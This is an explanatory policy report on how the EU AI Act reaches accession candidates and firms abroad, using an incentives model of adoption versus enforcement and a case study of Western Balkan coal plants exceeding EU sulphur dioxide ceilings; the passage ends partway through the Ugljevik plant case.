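# Whether EU AI rules spread through accession and trade, and whether they are enforced once adopted

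## What are the EU's AI rules, and how can they reach a country outside the Union?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages up to 2030. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its heaviest duties.

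The EU's AI Act is law in the 27 member states, but it can affect other countries by two routes. A country that wants to join the Union has to adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law, which now includes the Act. A firm outside the EU that sells AI there has to follow the Act for what it sells there. Neither route guarantees that anyone in the other country checks compliance. A country can copy an EU law faithfully and then set up no office to enforce it, provide no budget and bring no cases. The record of earlier candidates with other EU laws gives reason to ask whether this will happen with AI.

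### Rules for AI systems

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applications.

According to the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps and other systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides on credit, and safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. Providers may sell these systems only if they manage risks, document the system, allow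 for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the requirements. A third level carries only transparency duties, which the law firm Reed Smith says apply to AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates synthetic content, systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits, and deepfakes or text on matters of public interest. Most AI in use fits none of these descriptions and is subject to almost no duties.

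### Duties on general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models sit outside these four levels. They can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into products of their own; the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Chapter V of the Act puts duties on the company that develops the model, its provider, whatever product the model ends up in. Under Article 53 every provider must:

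- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

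Providers of free and open-source models do not owe the documentation or the information for other firms, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Beyond the ordinary duties, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

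Some of these duties are much harder to supervise than others. A lawyer can read a copyright policy and judge whether it is sufficient, but judging whether a company has properly evaluated a frontier model requires people who could run such an evaluation themselves, and they are scarce everywhere. Providers can rely on a code of practice if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's option to approve such a code through a formal legal act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect".

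### Who enforces what

Member states supervise most AI systems. Each must designate a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks systems on its market and can order their withdrawal, and each sets its own penalties within the Act's limits. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, working through one of its departments, the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

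In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU also widened the AI Office's power to supervise AI systems. The Office is now the only supervisor of systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems in policing, border control, finance and the courts. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. If a Spanish firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the Spanish authority supervises the tool and the Commission still supervises the model.

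For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. If a company obstructs an inspection, the state concerned must send assistance, including police where necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will. The amended Act also promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it commits no money.

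The right of entry covers premises "located in the Union", and the Commission has no authority in a country that copies the Act before joining. A word-for-word copy would therefore leave general-purpose models without a supervisor there unless the country gave the task to a body of its own. The candidates' draft laws have to settle who supervises these models.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

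The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply.

| Rule | Applies from | Date before the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | the same |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | the same |
| The same duties, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | the same |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | the same |
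| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | the same |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | no such ban |
| High-risk systems in listed uses (hiring, credit, exams and others) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

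Providers of general-purpose AI models had duties under the AI Act for a year before the Commission could fine them for a breach. Article 113, in the amended version in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applies the chapter on these models from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which contains the fines and applies from the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. By December 2026 the Commission had held the power to fine for four months. Article 111, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers of models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

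The high-risk duties had the longest delays. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, records a one-year delay for AI in regulated products. The delay for the uses the Act lists as high-risk is sixteen months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030.

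The legislators said they delayed the deadline because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some member states had still not set up their supervisors, despite two years' notice and a legal obligation to do so. A candidate country without a working AI authority in late 2026 is behind the text of the Act, but perhaps not so far behind some members in practice.

The amendments also change the text that candidate countries are copying. Besides changing the dates, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, softened the duty to train staff in AI, took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk track and eased the rules for mid-sized companies. A country that had drafted its bill from the 2024 version would have to revise all these provisions to stay aligned.

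### Why a regulation stops at the Union's border

EU law comes mainly in two forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies and courts work from the EU text itself. A directive sets aims that each state must write into its own law by a deadline, a step called transposition. Much EU environmental law consists of directives. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, are regulations. The 2026 amending act ends with the usual formula, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States."

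An EU regulation applies directly only in member states. The EU's treaties give its institutions power over the countries that have ratified them, so the AI Act has no legal force in Albania or Moldova. Before a country joins, the distinction between regulations and directives therefore largely disappears. Its parliament must write the content of a regulation into national law, just as it would with a directive, and neither the Commission nor the EU's Court of Justice can hold the country legally accountable if it does so badly or not at all.

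On the day a country joins the EU, the AI Act applies directly and replaces any national copy. National law then covers only what the Act leaves to member states, namely the designation of authorities, penalties and inspection procedures. Some governments therefore prefer a stand-by act, a law they pass before accession that takes effect on the day the country joins. This avoids the need for a temporary copy, but leaves citizens without the Act's protections until accession.

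Through trade, the rules bind firms rather than states. The law firm Cooley describes the Act as applying globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. A Serbian start-up that sells a CV-sorting tool to German employers will have to meet the high-risk duties for that tool once those duties apply, but it can still sell a different version in Belgrade. A model provider from outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can contact. Firms make a commercial decision about whether to follow the same practices for customers elsewhere. Scholars call it the Brussels Effect when firms do so, or when governments copy the rules because of the size of the EU market.

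### How a country joins

After a country applies, the member states decide whether to recognise it as a candidate and, later, whether to open talks. The Commission then compares the country's law with the acquis, subject by subject. Kyiv Post's *Four Enlargement Hopefuls Show Progress on EU Membership Bid* gives the number of subjects, called chapters, as 35. They range from taxation to food safety, and AI comes under the chapter on digital policy and media. Most chapters belong to one of six clusters, and the EU opens the chapters in each cluster together. The "fundamentals" cluster, on courts, rights and public administration, opens first and closes last.

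The EU sets conditions for each chapter. When the member states agree that a candidate country has met them, they close the chapter "provisionally", so they can reopen it if the country backslides or the acquis changes. Every autumn the European Commission reports on all the countries and recommends the next steps. In its 2025 enlargement communication, the Commission said the process is based on the "own-merits principle", meaning that each country advances at its own pace. Once every chapter is closed, the two sides sign an accession treaty, which every member state and the new member must ratify. *EU offers Serbia hope for membership, says more countries could join soon* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Naharnet, estimates that this last stage can take about a year.

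Nine countries are formal candidates for EU membership, and Kosovo is a potential candidate (The Brussels Times, *EU Enlargement*, 2025). "Candidates" below refers to all ten. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) summarises the Commission's reports of 4 November 2026, which found some candidates much closer to membership than others.

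| Country | Position in November 2026 | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | Most chapters provisionally closed; work on the accession treaty under way | Member in 2028 |
| Albania | All clusters open; could close its next four chapters | Could join in 2029 |
| Moldova | Four clusters open; ready to open the rest | Could join in 2029 |
| Ukraine | Four clusters open; ready to open the rest | Unlikely before 2030 |
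| Serbia | No substantive progress over the year; new government still to form after an October election | Years away |
| North Macedonia | Talks wait on constitutional amendments | None soon |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | "Increasingly disengaging", in the Commission's words | None soon |
| Kosovo | Reforms stalled during a long institutional crisis, which has since eased | Not yet a formal candidate |
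| Turkey | Talks at a standstill since 2018 | None |
| Georgia | Process "de facto halted" | None |

Montenegro will probably be the first country to adopt the AI Act through accession. It had closed 21 negotiating chapters when the Commission reported, and it closed two more on 6 November, on the free movement of goods and on food safety, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). Another two on 19 November left ten to close, and The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) described the country as slightly behind the Commission's schedule. The member states could still close the rest in December. All these dates depend on unanimous votes, and the EU has admitted nobody since Croatia in 2013, so they are better read as the Commission's hopes than as forecasts.

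The member states close an accession chapter when they are satisfied, on the Commission's advice, with a country's laws and its plans for applying them. Closure is weaker evidence of what officials and companies do afterwards.

### Three tests for a rule on paper

To tell whether an EU rule works in a country that has adopted it, one has to check whether the rule is in law, whether an authority applies it, and whether firms behave differently as a result.

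The law test is the easiest to settle, because one can check whether a statute is in force and compare its text with the EU original. Drafts, strategies and ministers' promises do not pass it.

The authority test takes more research, because the body needs staff, money and legal powers, not just a name in a statute. The best evidence that it has them is that it carries out inspections, issues orders and imposes fines that survive in court. A low number of fines can mean that companies comply or that nobody checks, and one has to know how many cases the authority opened to tell which.

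The behaviour test is the one that matters to the public, but it is the hardest to apply because behaviour can change for reasons other than enforcement. Emissions, for example, can fall because factories close rather than because inspectors visit. The test is even harder to apply to AI, because the large model providers already have to follow the Act to sell in the EU. If one of them publishes a training-data summary that people in Tirana can read, Albania's authorities may have had nothing to do with it.

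A rule that passes the law test but fails the other two is paper compliance. The tests also apply to the EU itself. Its rules for high-risk AI have been law since 2024, but no authority can enforce them before December 2027.

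## Why would a government adopt EU rules, and when would it enforce them?

EU rules cost a candidate country money and political effort years before membership brings it anything in return. The best-known explanation of why governments adopt them anyway is the external incentives model, which the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier developed from the ten formerly communist countries that joined the Union in 2004 and 2007. The model treats accession as a bargain. The EU sets conditions and offers a reward, and a government accepts if it expects to gain more from the reward than it loses by meeting the conditions. If it refuses, the EU usually just keeps the reward. In simplified form, a government adopts a rule when

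credibility × reward > cost at home

where credibility is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how firmly the government believes that the reward depends on what it does.

In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) drew on case studies of many policy areas and found that this bargain explained the spread of EU rules better than rival explanations did. Its success varied with the credibility of the conditions and the domestic cost of adoption. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) tested the model on later candidates. They recall that governments had adopted EU rules only selectively before the EU offered membership, and that its conditions became the main driver afterwards.

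### What makes a condition effective

Governments respond best to clear conditions. A government that does not know exactly what the EU wants will delay or take the wrong measures. It will also look for signs of which conditions the EU regards as essential. The EU can easily specify the AI law it wants, because a parliament can copy the AI Act. It is less clear that the EU regards AI rules as essential, since it is hard to imagine the member states refusing a country membership over its AI supervision alone.

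The size and speed of the reward matter too. Membership brings money and votes in the Council, so it outweighs any aid package, but a reward ten years away gives a government facing an election next year little reason to act. Croatia met politically painful EU demands when the reward was close. It cooperated with the war crimes tribunal over General Ante Gotovina when the start of accession talks depended on it, and it arrested a former prime minister from the governing party as the talks neared their end.

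For the EU's conditions to be credible, a government has to believe that the EU will withhold the reward if the government fails to comply and grant it if the government does. In 2016 the Western Balkans accounted for about 1% of EU imports, while the EU accounted for almost 75% of the region's trade. The EU would lose little by refusing such small partners, which makes the threat believable, but for the same reason they may doubt that it will ever grant the reward. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, the promise becomes more credible and the threat less credible during the talks, as the EU invests in preparing a country.

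A government that adopts EU rules may lose votes or a coalition partner, face an interest group or state body with the power to block them, or lack the staff and money to carry them out. In Central and Eastern Europe, political difficulties mattered mainly for conditions on democracy and the rule of law. They mattered much less for the acquis, the body of EU law, which includes subjects such as product standards that rarely bring down a government. An AI law is probably also easy to pass. It becomes harder to carry out when an authority has to hire engineers or tell the interior ministry that its face recognition system is illegal.

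### Persuasion and domestic demand

Two other explanations compete with this one. Checkel's *Why Comply?* examines how argument and social learning can lead officials to accept a norm without any reward. In the second explanation, which political scientists call lesson-drawing, a government copies an EU rule because it solves a problem the government already has.

A parliament could pass an EU-style law under any of the three accounts, so the law by itself does not show which is right. Cases where the government disliked the rule or the reward was missing are more informative. Kelley (2004) studied both kinds in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, dividing disputes over ethnic minority laws in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania during the 1990s into 64 cases. Kelley compared cases where European organisations stayed out, cases where they only argued and shamed, and cases where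 they also made membership depend on the outcome.

When the organisations stayed out, 4 of 20 cases ended in a law at least partly in line with international standards, compared with 23 of 44 when they got involved. Membership conditions accounted for most of the difference. Almost three-quarters of the cases with such conditions produced a fully compatible law, compared with 8% of the cases with persuasion alone. When opposition at home was strong, Kelley's statistical estimate of the chance of a compatible law was 3% with persuasion and 57% with membership conditions added. Toomas Ilves, Estonia's foreign minister at the time, said of a candidate's position, "your choice is to abide by them or decide not to join."

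Persuasion still played a part, since the organisations never used conditions without it, and advisers often shaped the content of laws that governments passed to gain membership. The cases also overlap somewhat, and citizenship for Russian speakers was far more divisive than AI is likely to be. The study is therefore strong evidence that conditions can overcome resistance, but only weak evidence about rules that hardly anyone resists.

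Countries where the prospect of membership faded provide a second check. Macedonia passed many EU-inspired laws after it applied in 2004, and the Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but Greece blocked them from 2009 in a dispute over the country's name. Reform slowed from 2010, then picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a settlement seemed possible. In Turkey, reform weakened after 2005, as membership became less likely and the political consensus behind it broke down. Some work on EU rules continued in areas where the government had its own reasons to pursue it or where officials belonged to European networks. This fits the rival accounts, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude that persuasion and domestic demand matter mostly where credible conditions are absent.

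Their test has limits, since they were reviewing their own model and both countries had other problems. In Macedonia, the government at the time was also taking control of state institutions for its own benefit. But the timing of the brief revival is harder to explain without the reward.

### From passing a law to enforcing it

Kelley measured legislation and considered implementation only where it helped explain a case. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier warned that candidate countries had often adopted EU rules only superficially. The model needs another term to cover enforcement, because Commission officials can read a statute from Brussels but cannot see whether anyone applies it.

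The added term is detection, the chance that the EU finds out that a government is not enforcing a rule. Suppose a government that enforces pays the cost and receives the reward if the EU keeps its promise. A government that does not enforce saves the cost, and it loses the reward only if the EU both notices and acts. The difference between the two comes down to one condition. A government enforces when

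detection × credibility × reward > cost of enforcement

Credibility here is the chance that the EU rewards a country it believes has complied, multiplied by the chance that it withholds the reward from one it has caught breaking the rules.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reward is worth 100, credibility is 0.5 and the cost of enforcement is 20. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, so the government does not enforce the law. If the chance of detection is 0.6, the left side is 30, and the government enforces it. The EU is nearly certain to notice a missing statute, so for the decision to pass the law, detection is close to 1 and the left side is close to 50. If the cost of passing the law is 5, the government will pass it whether or not it would enforce it. A government can therefore adopt a rule and not enforce it without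 being inconsistent.

With the reward and the cost held at the same values, credibility decides how much monitoring the EU needs.

| Credibility | Detection chance above which the government enforces |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 or lower | none is high enough |

Below a certain level of credibility, more inspectors from Brussels have no effect on enforcement. Delay also weakens the incentive to enforce. If the government discounts the future by 10% a year, a reward of 100 that is five years off is worth about 62 today. For the country that enforced at a detection chance of 0.6, the expected gain from enforcing falls to 18.6, below the cost of 20, so it stops.

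A real government does not base its decision on a single number. The reward for enforcing one rule is smaller than the value of membership as a whole, because the likely penalty for neglecting it is a delay in one chapter of the accession talks. A government may want to enforce a rule but lack the staff, in which case training and money would help more than a bigger reward. A government that wants safe AI for its own reasons may give up almost nothing by enforcing the rule, so EU monitoring may not matter. If a government no longer wants the reward, as in Georgia, no amount of monitoring will persuade it to enforce the rule.

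The main difficulty with AI rules is detecting when a government fails to enforce them. An outsider can count an authority's staff or the cases it has opened. But the Commission would need technical expertise to find out whether a ministry's software discriminates, or whether a regulator has understood a model provider's safety tests, and it is short of that expertise even inside the EU.

### The accession method since 2020

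The Commission proposed the present method of negotiation in February 2020, and the member states endorsed it a month later. The method kept the older rule that the chapters on courts and fundamental rights open first and close last, with benchmarks at the start, middle and close. It also grouped the chapters into clusters and made the rewards and penalties clearer. A country that reforms quickly can expect more money and earlier access to EU programmes and markets. If it backslides, the EU can suspend talks, reopen closed chapters, cut funds or withdraw the early access.

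A country also has to meet the interim benchmarks on the rule of law before it can close further chapters. Montenegro had closed three chapters in twelve years of talks when the member states agreed in June 2024 that it had met these benchmarks. By the Commission's report in November 2026, it had closed 21. The method doesn't explain all of this progress, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made the EU keener on enlargement. But the sequence fits the model, since the burst of activity followed a clear condition with an immediate reward.

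Benchmarks raise the chance of detection when they require results, such as convictions in corruption cases, but do little when they require a statute or a plan. High-risk AI rules have no results to measure yet because they do not apply even inside the EU until December 2027. A country that finishes its accession talks before then, as Montenegro hopes to, cannot show that it enforces them.

### Payments for reforms

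The EU can also pay or withhold money several times before a country joins, though this is a smaller reward than membership. The Commission launched the Growth Plan for the Western Balkans in 2023, and the plan's Reform and Growth Facility has €6 billion for 2024 to 2027. Each government agrees a list of reforms. The Commission checks progress every six months and pays for the reforms it finds complete.

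On 4 December 2026 the Commission paid out almost €338 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia with €338m for reforms* (2026). Albania received €185.7 million, Montenegro €80.8 million and North Macedonia €70.7 million. A little under half of the total goes to state budgets and the rest to investment projects. The Facility has now released €1.01 billion, about a sixth of its total, with one year of the programme left.

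The slow pace is partly a sign that the conditions are real. *EU set to reallocate Western Balkans funding for 'frontrunners'* (Euronews, 2026) described plans to move money away from countries that were missing their reform deadlines. In December the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, confirmed 15% more for Montenegro and Albania and 10% more for North Macedonia, according to *EU's Growth Plan to reallocate tens of millions by mid-2027* (The New Union Post, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina loses the most. *EU zavrće pipu zbog nerada na Zapadnom Balkanu, BiH najveći gubitnik* (Dnevni avaz, 2026) reported that the country had carried out none of the required reforms, mainly because of its complicated institutions. Withholding money penalizes the country but does not fix those institutions.

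The Ukraine Facility applies the same principle on a larger scale, with up to €50 billion for 2024 to 2027. Ukraine missed 15 benchmarks in 2025, and a Ukrainian monitoring coalition estimated that this put over €3.9 billion at risk, according to Kyiv Post's *Analysts Warn Ukraine May Lose €4B in EU Aid Over Reforms*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), from April, therefore provided for only partial payment of the seventh instalment. ECDPM, a think tank on international cooperation, judged the conditions credible enough to have produced a partial payment, but noted that the EU has since added a €90 billion loan for 2026 and 2027. The EU can reduce an instalment to a country at war, but it could hardly stop funding the country altogether, and Kyiv knows this. ECDPM's *Ukraine and the EU* argues that the conditions ultimately depend on whether Ukrainian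 society sees the reforms as legitimate, so domestic demand matters here too.

There are few independent checks on how the Commission applies these conditions. The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, gave an opinion on the Western Balkans fund while it was still a proposal. According to Eunews (2024), the auditors welcomed the stricter link between payments and reforms but criticised the Commission for planning only to comment on governments' reform lists, when it should be able to require changes. If the Commission can only comment, governments can choose easy reforms.

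The European Court of Auditors' *Western Balkans Investment Framework* (2026) examines a related fund that pays for infrastructure. Recipients had received €527 million of the €2.7 billion allocated between 2015 and mid-2025, and the auditors found delays and shortcomings in supervision and monitoring. These findings raise doubts about the EU's ability to see what happens on the ground, but they don't show whether the Commission has been strict or lenient with reform payments. There appears to be no audit of those payments yet. The auditors' programme for 2026 and 2027 includes a report on the Ukraine instruments, according to EU-CORD (2026), a network of Christian aid organisations.

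None of the reforms that the Commission named in December in connection with these payments concerns an AI law or an AI authority. The named reforms include digital skills in Montenegrin schools, stronger cybersecurity institutions in North Macedonia, food safety, company law and the fight against corruption. The full lists are longer, but these examples suggest that a government that neglected AI supervision would have lost no money in that round.

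### Roadmaps and early access

In November 2026 the Commission tried to bring the main reward, membership, closer by issuing one-year "indicative roadmaps" for the four countries furthest ahead. Xinhua's *EU sets out accession roadmaps, urges Ukraine to accelerate reforms* (2026) gives the dates by which each could finish negotiating: the end of 2026 for Montenegro, 2027 for Albania, early 2028 for Moldova and the end of 2028 for Ukraine. These are dates for finishing talks, not for joining. *Brussels’ new roadmap puts Moldova ahead of Russia-attacked Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine's roadmap contains no joining date and ties progress to court and anti-corruption reforms that parliament must pass in wartime.

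The Commission also proposed a common framework for gradual integration, which lets candidates into parts of the EU's work before they join. The framework covers sectors including energy, transport, digital policy and defence, and dialogues on them should begin by about May 2027. The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration* (2026) quotes the Commission's aim of a "coherent, strategic and predictable" approach to opening up EU programmes and agencies.

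Earlier experience suggests that such steps can work. The standard example is visa-free travel, where the Western Balkan governments met demanding conditions for a benefit that voters would notice at once. Early access to much of the single market does leave a country with less to gain from joining. But the EU can withdraw access to a programme far more easily than it can end a country's candidacy, so a threat to do so is more believable. If the Commission wanted to attach a condition on AI supervision to a near-term, reversible benefit, the digital dialogue would be the obvious place.

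### Can the EU keep its promise?

All this assumes that a country which meets the conditions gets the reward. The Commission cannot guarantee that, because each step needs the consent of every member state. France's constitution requires a referendum on new members unless parliament approves by a three-fifths majority. Greece vetoed Macedonia's progress over the country's name, not its courts or environmental law. The country became North Macedonia in 2019 to end the dispute, but France and Bulgaria then raised objections of their own. It is still waiting to join, and its government has good reason to doubt the EU's promises.

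The Commission's proposals do little about this. Its reviews of EU policies before enlargement, published in October 2026, discuss passerelle clauses, which let member states replace unanimity with majority voting without a new treaty. But the reviews have no legal force, as The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) points out, and member states would have to agree unanimously to use the clauses. A year earlier, Agence Europe's *European Commission advocates a Union of 30 members by 2030* noted that the Commission backed enlargement without mentioning the internal reforms enlargement would need.

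The objection lowers credibility in the model, by different amounts for different countries, but doesn't change the model's logic. Macedonia and Turkey reformed less once the promise of membership faded, as the inequality implies. Vetoes also matter less for money, since no single government can stop a Growth Plan payment. North Macedonia has earned €212.8 million from the Facility while its accession talks are stalled, and its latest payment rewarded progress on the electricity market, cybersecurity and rule-of-law legislation. So a blocked candidate can still respond to a smaller reward that it trusts. But the money has so far rewarded reforms other than AI rules, which leaves membership as the main incentive for adopting them.

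Montenegro has the opposite problem, because the promise of membership has rarely looked firmer but the threat to withhold it has weakened. The member states set up a group to draft its accession treaty in May 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession* describes the budget terms now under negotiation. Few governments would hold up a nearly finished treaty over an AI regulator. Suppose in the illustration that the chance of the EU granting membership as promised is 0.95 and the chance that it would withhold membership over AI is 0.1. Credibility is the product of the two, 0.095. Even if detection were certain, the expected benefit of enforcing would be 9.5 against an enforcement cost of 20, so Montenegro's government would have to want AI supervision for its own reasons.

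## Did environmental law adopted on the way to membership reduce pollution?

Governments in the Western Balkans agreed by treaty in 2005 to apply an EU air pollution law, which their coal-fired power stations have had to meet since 1 January 2018. In most years since then, the plants have together emitted about six times as much sulphur dioxide as the law allows.

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and turns into fine particles that the wind carries across borders. A modelling study that Euronews (2021) reported attributed nearly 19,000 deaths between 2018 and 2020 to the region's coal plants, more than half of them in EU countries. About 12,000 of the deaths resulted from emissions above the legal limits, according to Balkan Green Energy News. The deaths in its own member countries gave the EU a reason to want the law enforced.

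### The treaty and its limits

The law reached these countries through the Energy Community, an organisation that extends the EU's energy market to its neighbours. Its members are the EU and nine of the ten candidates, all except Turkey. The nine candidates agreed to apply EU energy law in their energy sectors, along with parts of EU environmental and competition law. This duty is more binding than a promise made in accession talks, because a government that ignores it breaks a treaty already in force.

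One of these laws is the Large Combustion Plants Directive of 2001, which covers plants that burn fuel with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more. It limits three pollutants: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust. The EU had replaced it with a stricter law at home before it applied in the Balkans, so the candidates only had to reach an outdated standard. As Ciuta, Gallop and Pehchevski (2020) explain in *Comply or Close*, a government could comply in three ways:

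- Each plant meets the limit for each pollutant in its exhaust gas.
- The government adds up the emissions of its older plants and keeps the total under a national ceiling, which falls in steps until 2027. Cleaner plants can then make up for dirtier ones.
- The government opts a plant out. The plant needs no new filters but may run for only 20,000 hours, a little over two years of continuous operation, between the start of 2018 and the end of 2023. After that it must close or meet the stricter limits for new plants.

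Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, North Macedonia and Serbia put most of their coal plants under national ceilings, and Bosnia and Serbia opted out a few old units. Montenegro opted out its only coal plant, Pljevlja. Albania has no working coal plant. According to the Energy Community's *Emissions into air*, all large plants must meet the EU's newer Industrial Emissions Directive starting in 2028.

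Governments report each plant's emissions to the European Environment Agency by 31 March of the following year, and the agency publishes them, so anyone can compare a country's emissions with its ceiling. In 2019 the plants under the four national ceilings emitted 617,281 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, 5.95 times their combined ceiling of 103,682 tonnes.

The data are rough. In 2020 almost half of the region's coal plants lacked the continuous monitoring that the directive requires, so their operators estimated annual totals from monthly or even quarterly measurements. Kosovo's report for 2019 was password-protected. The agency still publishes the data with a quality warning in its *Reported information on large combustion plants under the Energy Community Treaty* (2025). Measurement errors could change whether a plant just above its limit is found to comply, but they can hardly explain a result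 six times the limit.

### Emissions against the ceilings

CEE Bankwatch Network, an alliance of environmental groups, has compared emissions with the ceilings every year since 2019. It campaigns against coal, but it uses the governments' own figures. The Energy Community's Secretariat, its permanent staff in Vienna, reached a similar conclusion. Its 2019 assessment found that every coal-burning member exceeded its ceiling for at least one pollutant (Balkan Green Energy News, *Power plants in BiH, Montenegro, Serbia at risk of early closure*, 2019).

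The table gives the combined emissions of the four countries as a multiple of their combined ceilings, so 1.0 would be full compliance.

| Year | Sulphur dioxide | Dust | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | just over 6 | 1.6 | below 1 |
| 2019 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The first two rows come from Ciuta and colleagues, the next two from Balkan Green Energy News, which covers Bankwatch's report each year, and the last from Bankwatch's *Western Balkan governments must finally penalise illegal coal pollution* (2026). The plants also broke the rules in the years between those shown. In 2022 sulphur dioxide emissions were 5.6 times the ceiling, and nitrogen oxides exceeded their regional ceiling for the first time.

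Nitrogen oxides are the only pollutant for which the region as a whole ever complied, and it did so while the ceiling was at its highest. The plants exceeded the ceiling once it was lowered, so the early compliance probably resulted from a generous limit rather than from government action.

The countries differed a good deal at the start. The next table shows 2019, except for Kosovo, where the figures are for 2018.

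| Country | Sulphur dioxide | Dust | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 8.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Kosovo | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| North Macedonia | 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Serbia | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kosovo's dust figure depends on which ceiling one uses. The government's published plan allowed 3,993 tonnes, which would put emissions at 1.3 times the ceiling, while an unpublished annex allowed 1,382 tonnes.

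In 2025 Bosnia's plants emitted 196,940 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, 12.7 times their ceiling, and Serbia's emitted 177,756 tonnes, 5.1 times theirs. Serbia's emissions had fallen by 42% since 2019, but its ceiling had fallen by more than a third, so the multiple hardly improved. Bosnia's emissions rose by 4% over the same period while its ceiling fell.

Serbia's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 30% in 2024, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2025), largely because of desulphurisation systems at two power plants. The country's biggest plant, Nikola Tesla A, started up a €215 million system in April, and another at Kostolac B began to reduce emissions the same year. But the investment came six years late and was too small, and both plants still emitted more than twice what their ceilings allowed.

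Dust emissions, by contrast, rose. North Macedonia's Bitola plant doubled its dust emissions in a year and emitted 7,675 tonnes in 2025, more than the 7,094 tonnes allowed for all four countries combined. Serbia had been the only country still within its dust limit, but it exceeded that limit in 2025, according to RERI, a Serbian environmental law institute cited in Mašina's *Termoelektrane u Srbiji i BiH krše međunarodne obaveze* (2026).

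### Ugljevik, a plant that left its filter off

Ugljevik, a power plant in north-east Bosnia that burns high-sulphur coal, was the worst polluter in the region, but it had a desulphurisation unit before Serbia's Nikola Tesla A did. The Japan International Cooperation Agency agreed in 2009 to lend the money for the unit, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Construction began only in 2017, and test runs started in December 2019, almost two years after the limits took effect.

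Two months later the operator ran into a technical problem. The new unit works only if the plant's dust filters clean the gas first, and those filters, which a contractor had overhauled three years earlier, were not working properly. This kind of failure looks like a lack of capacity, which more money and better engineers could solve.

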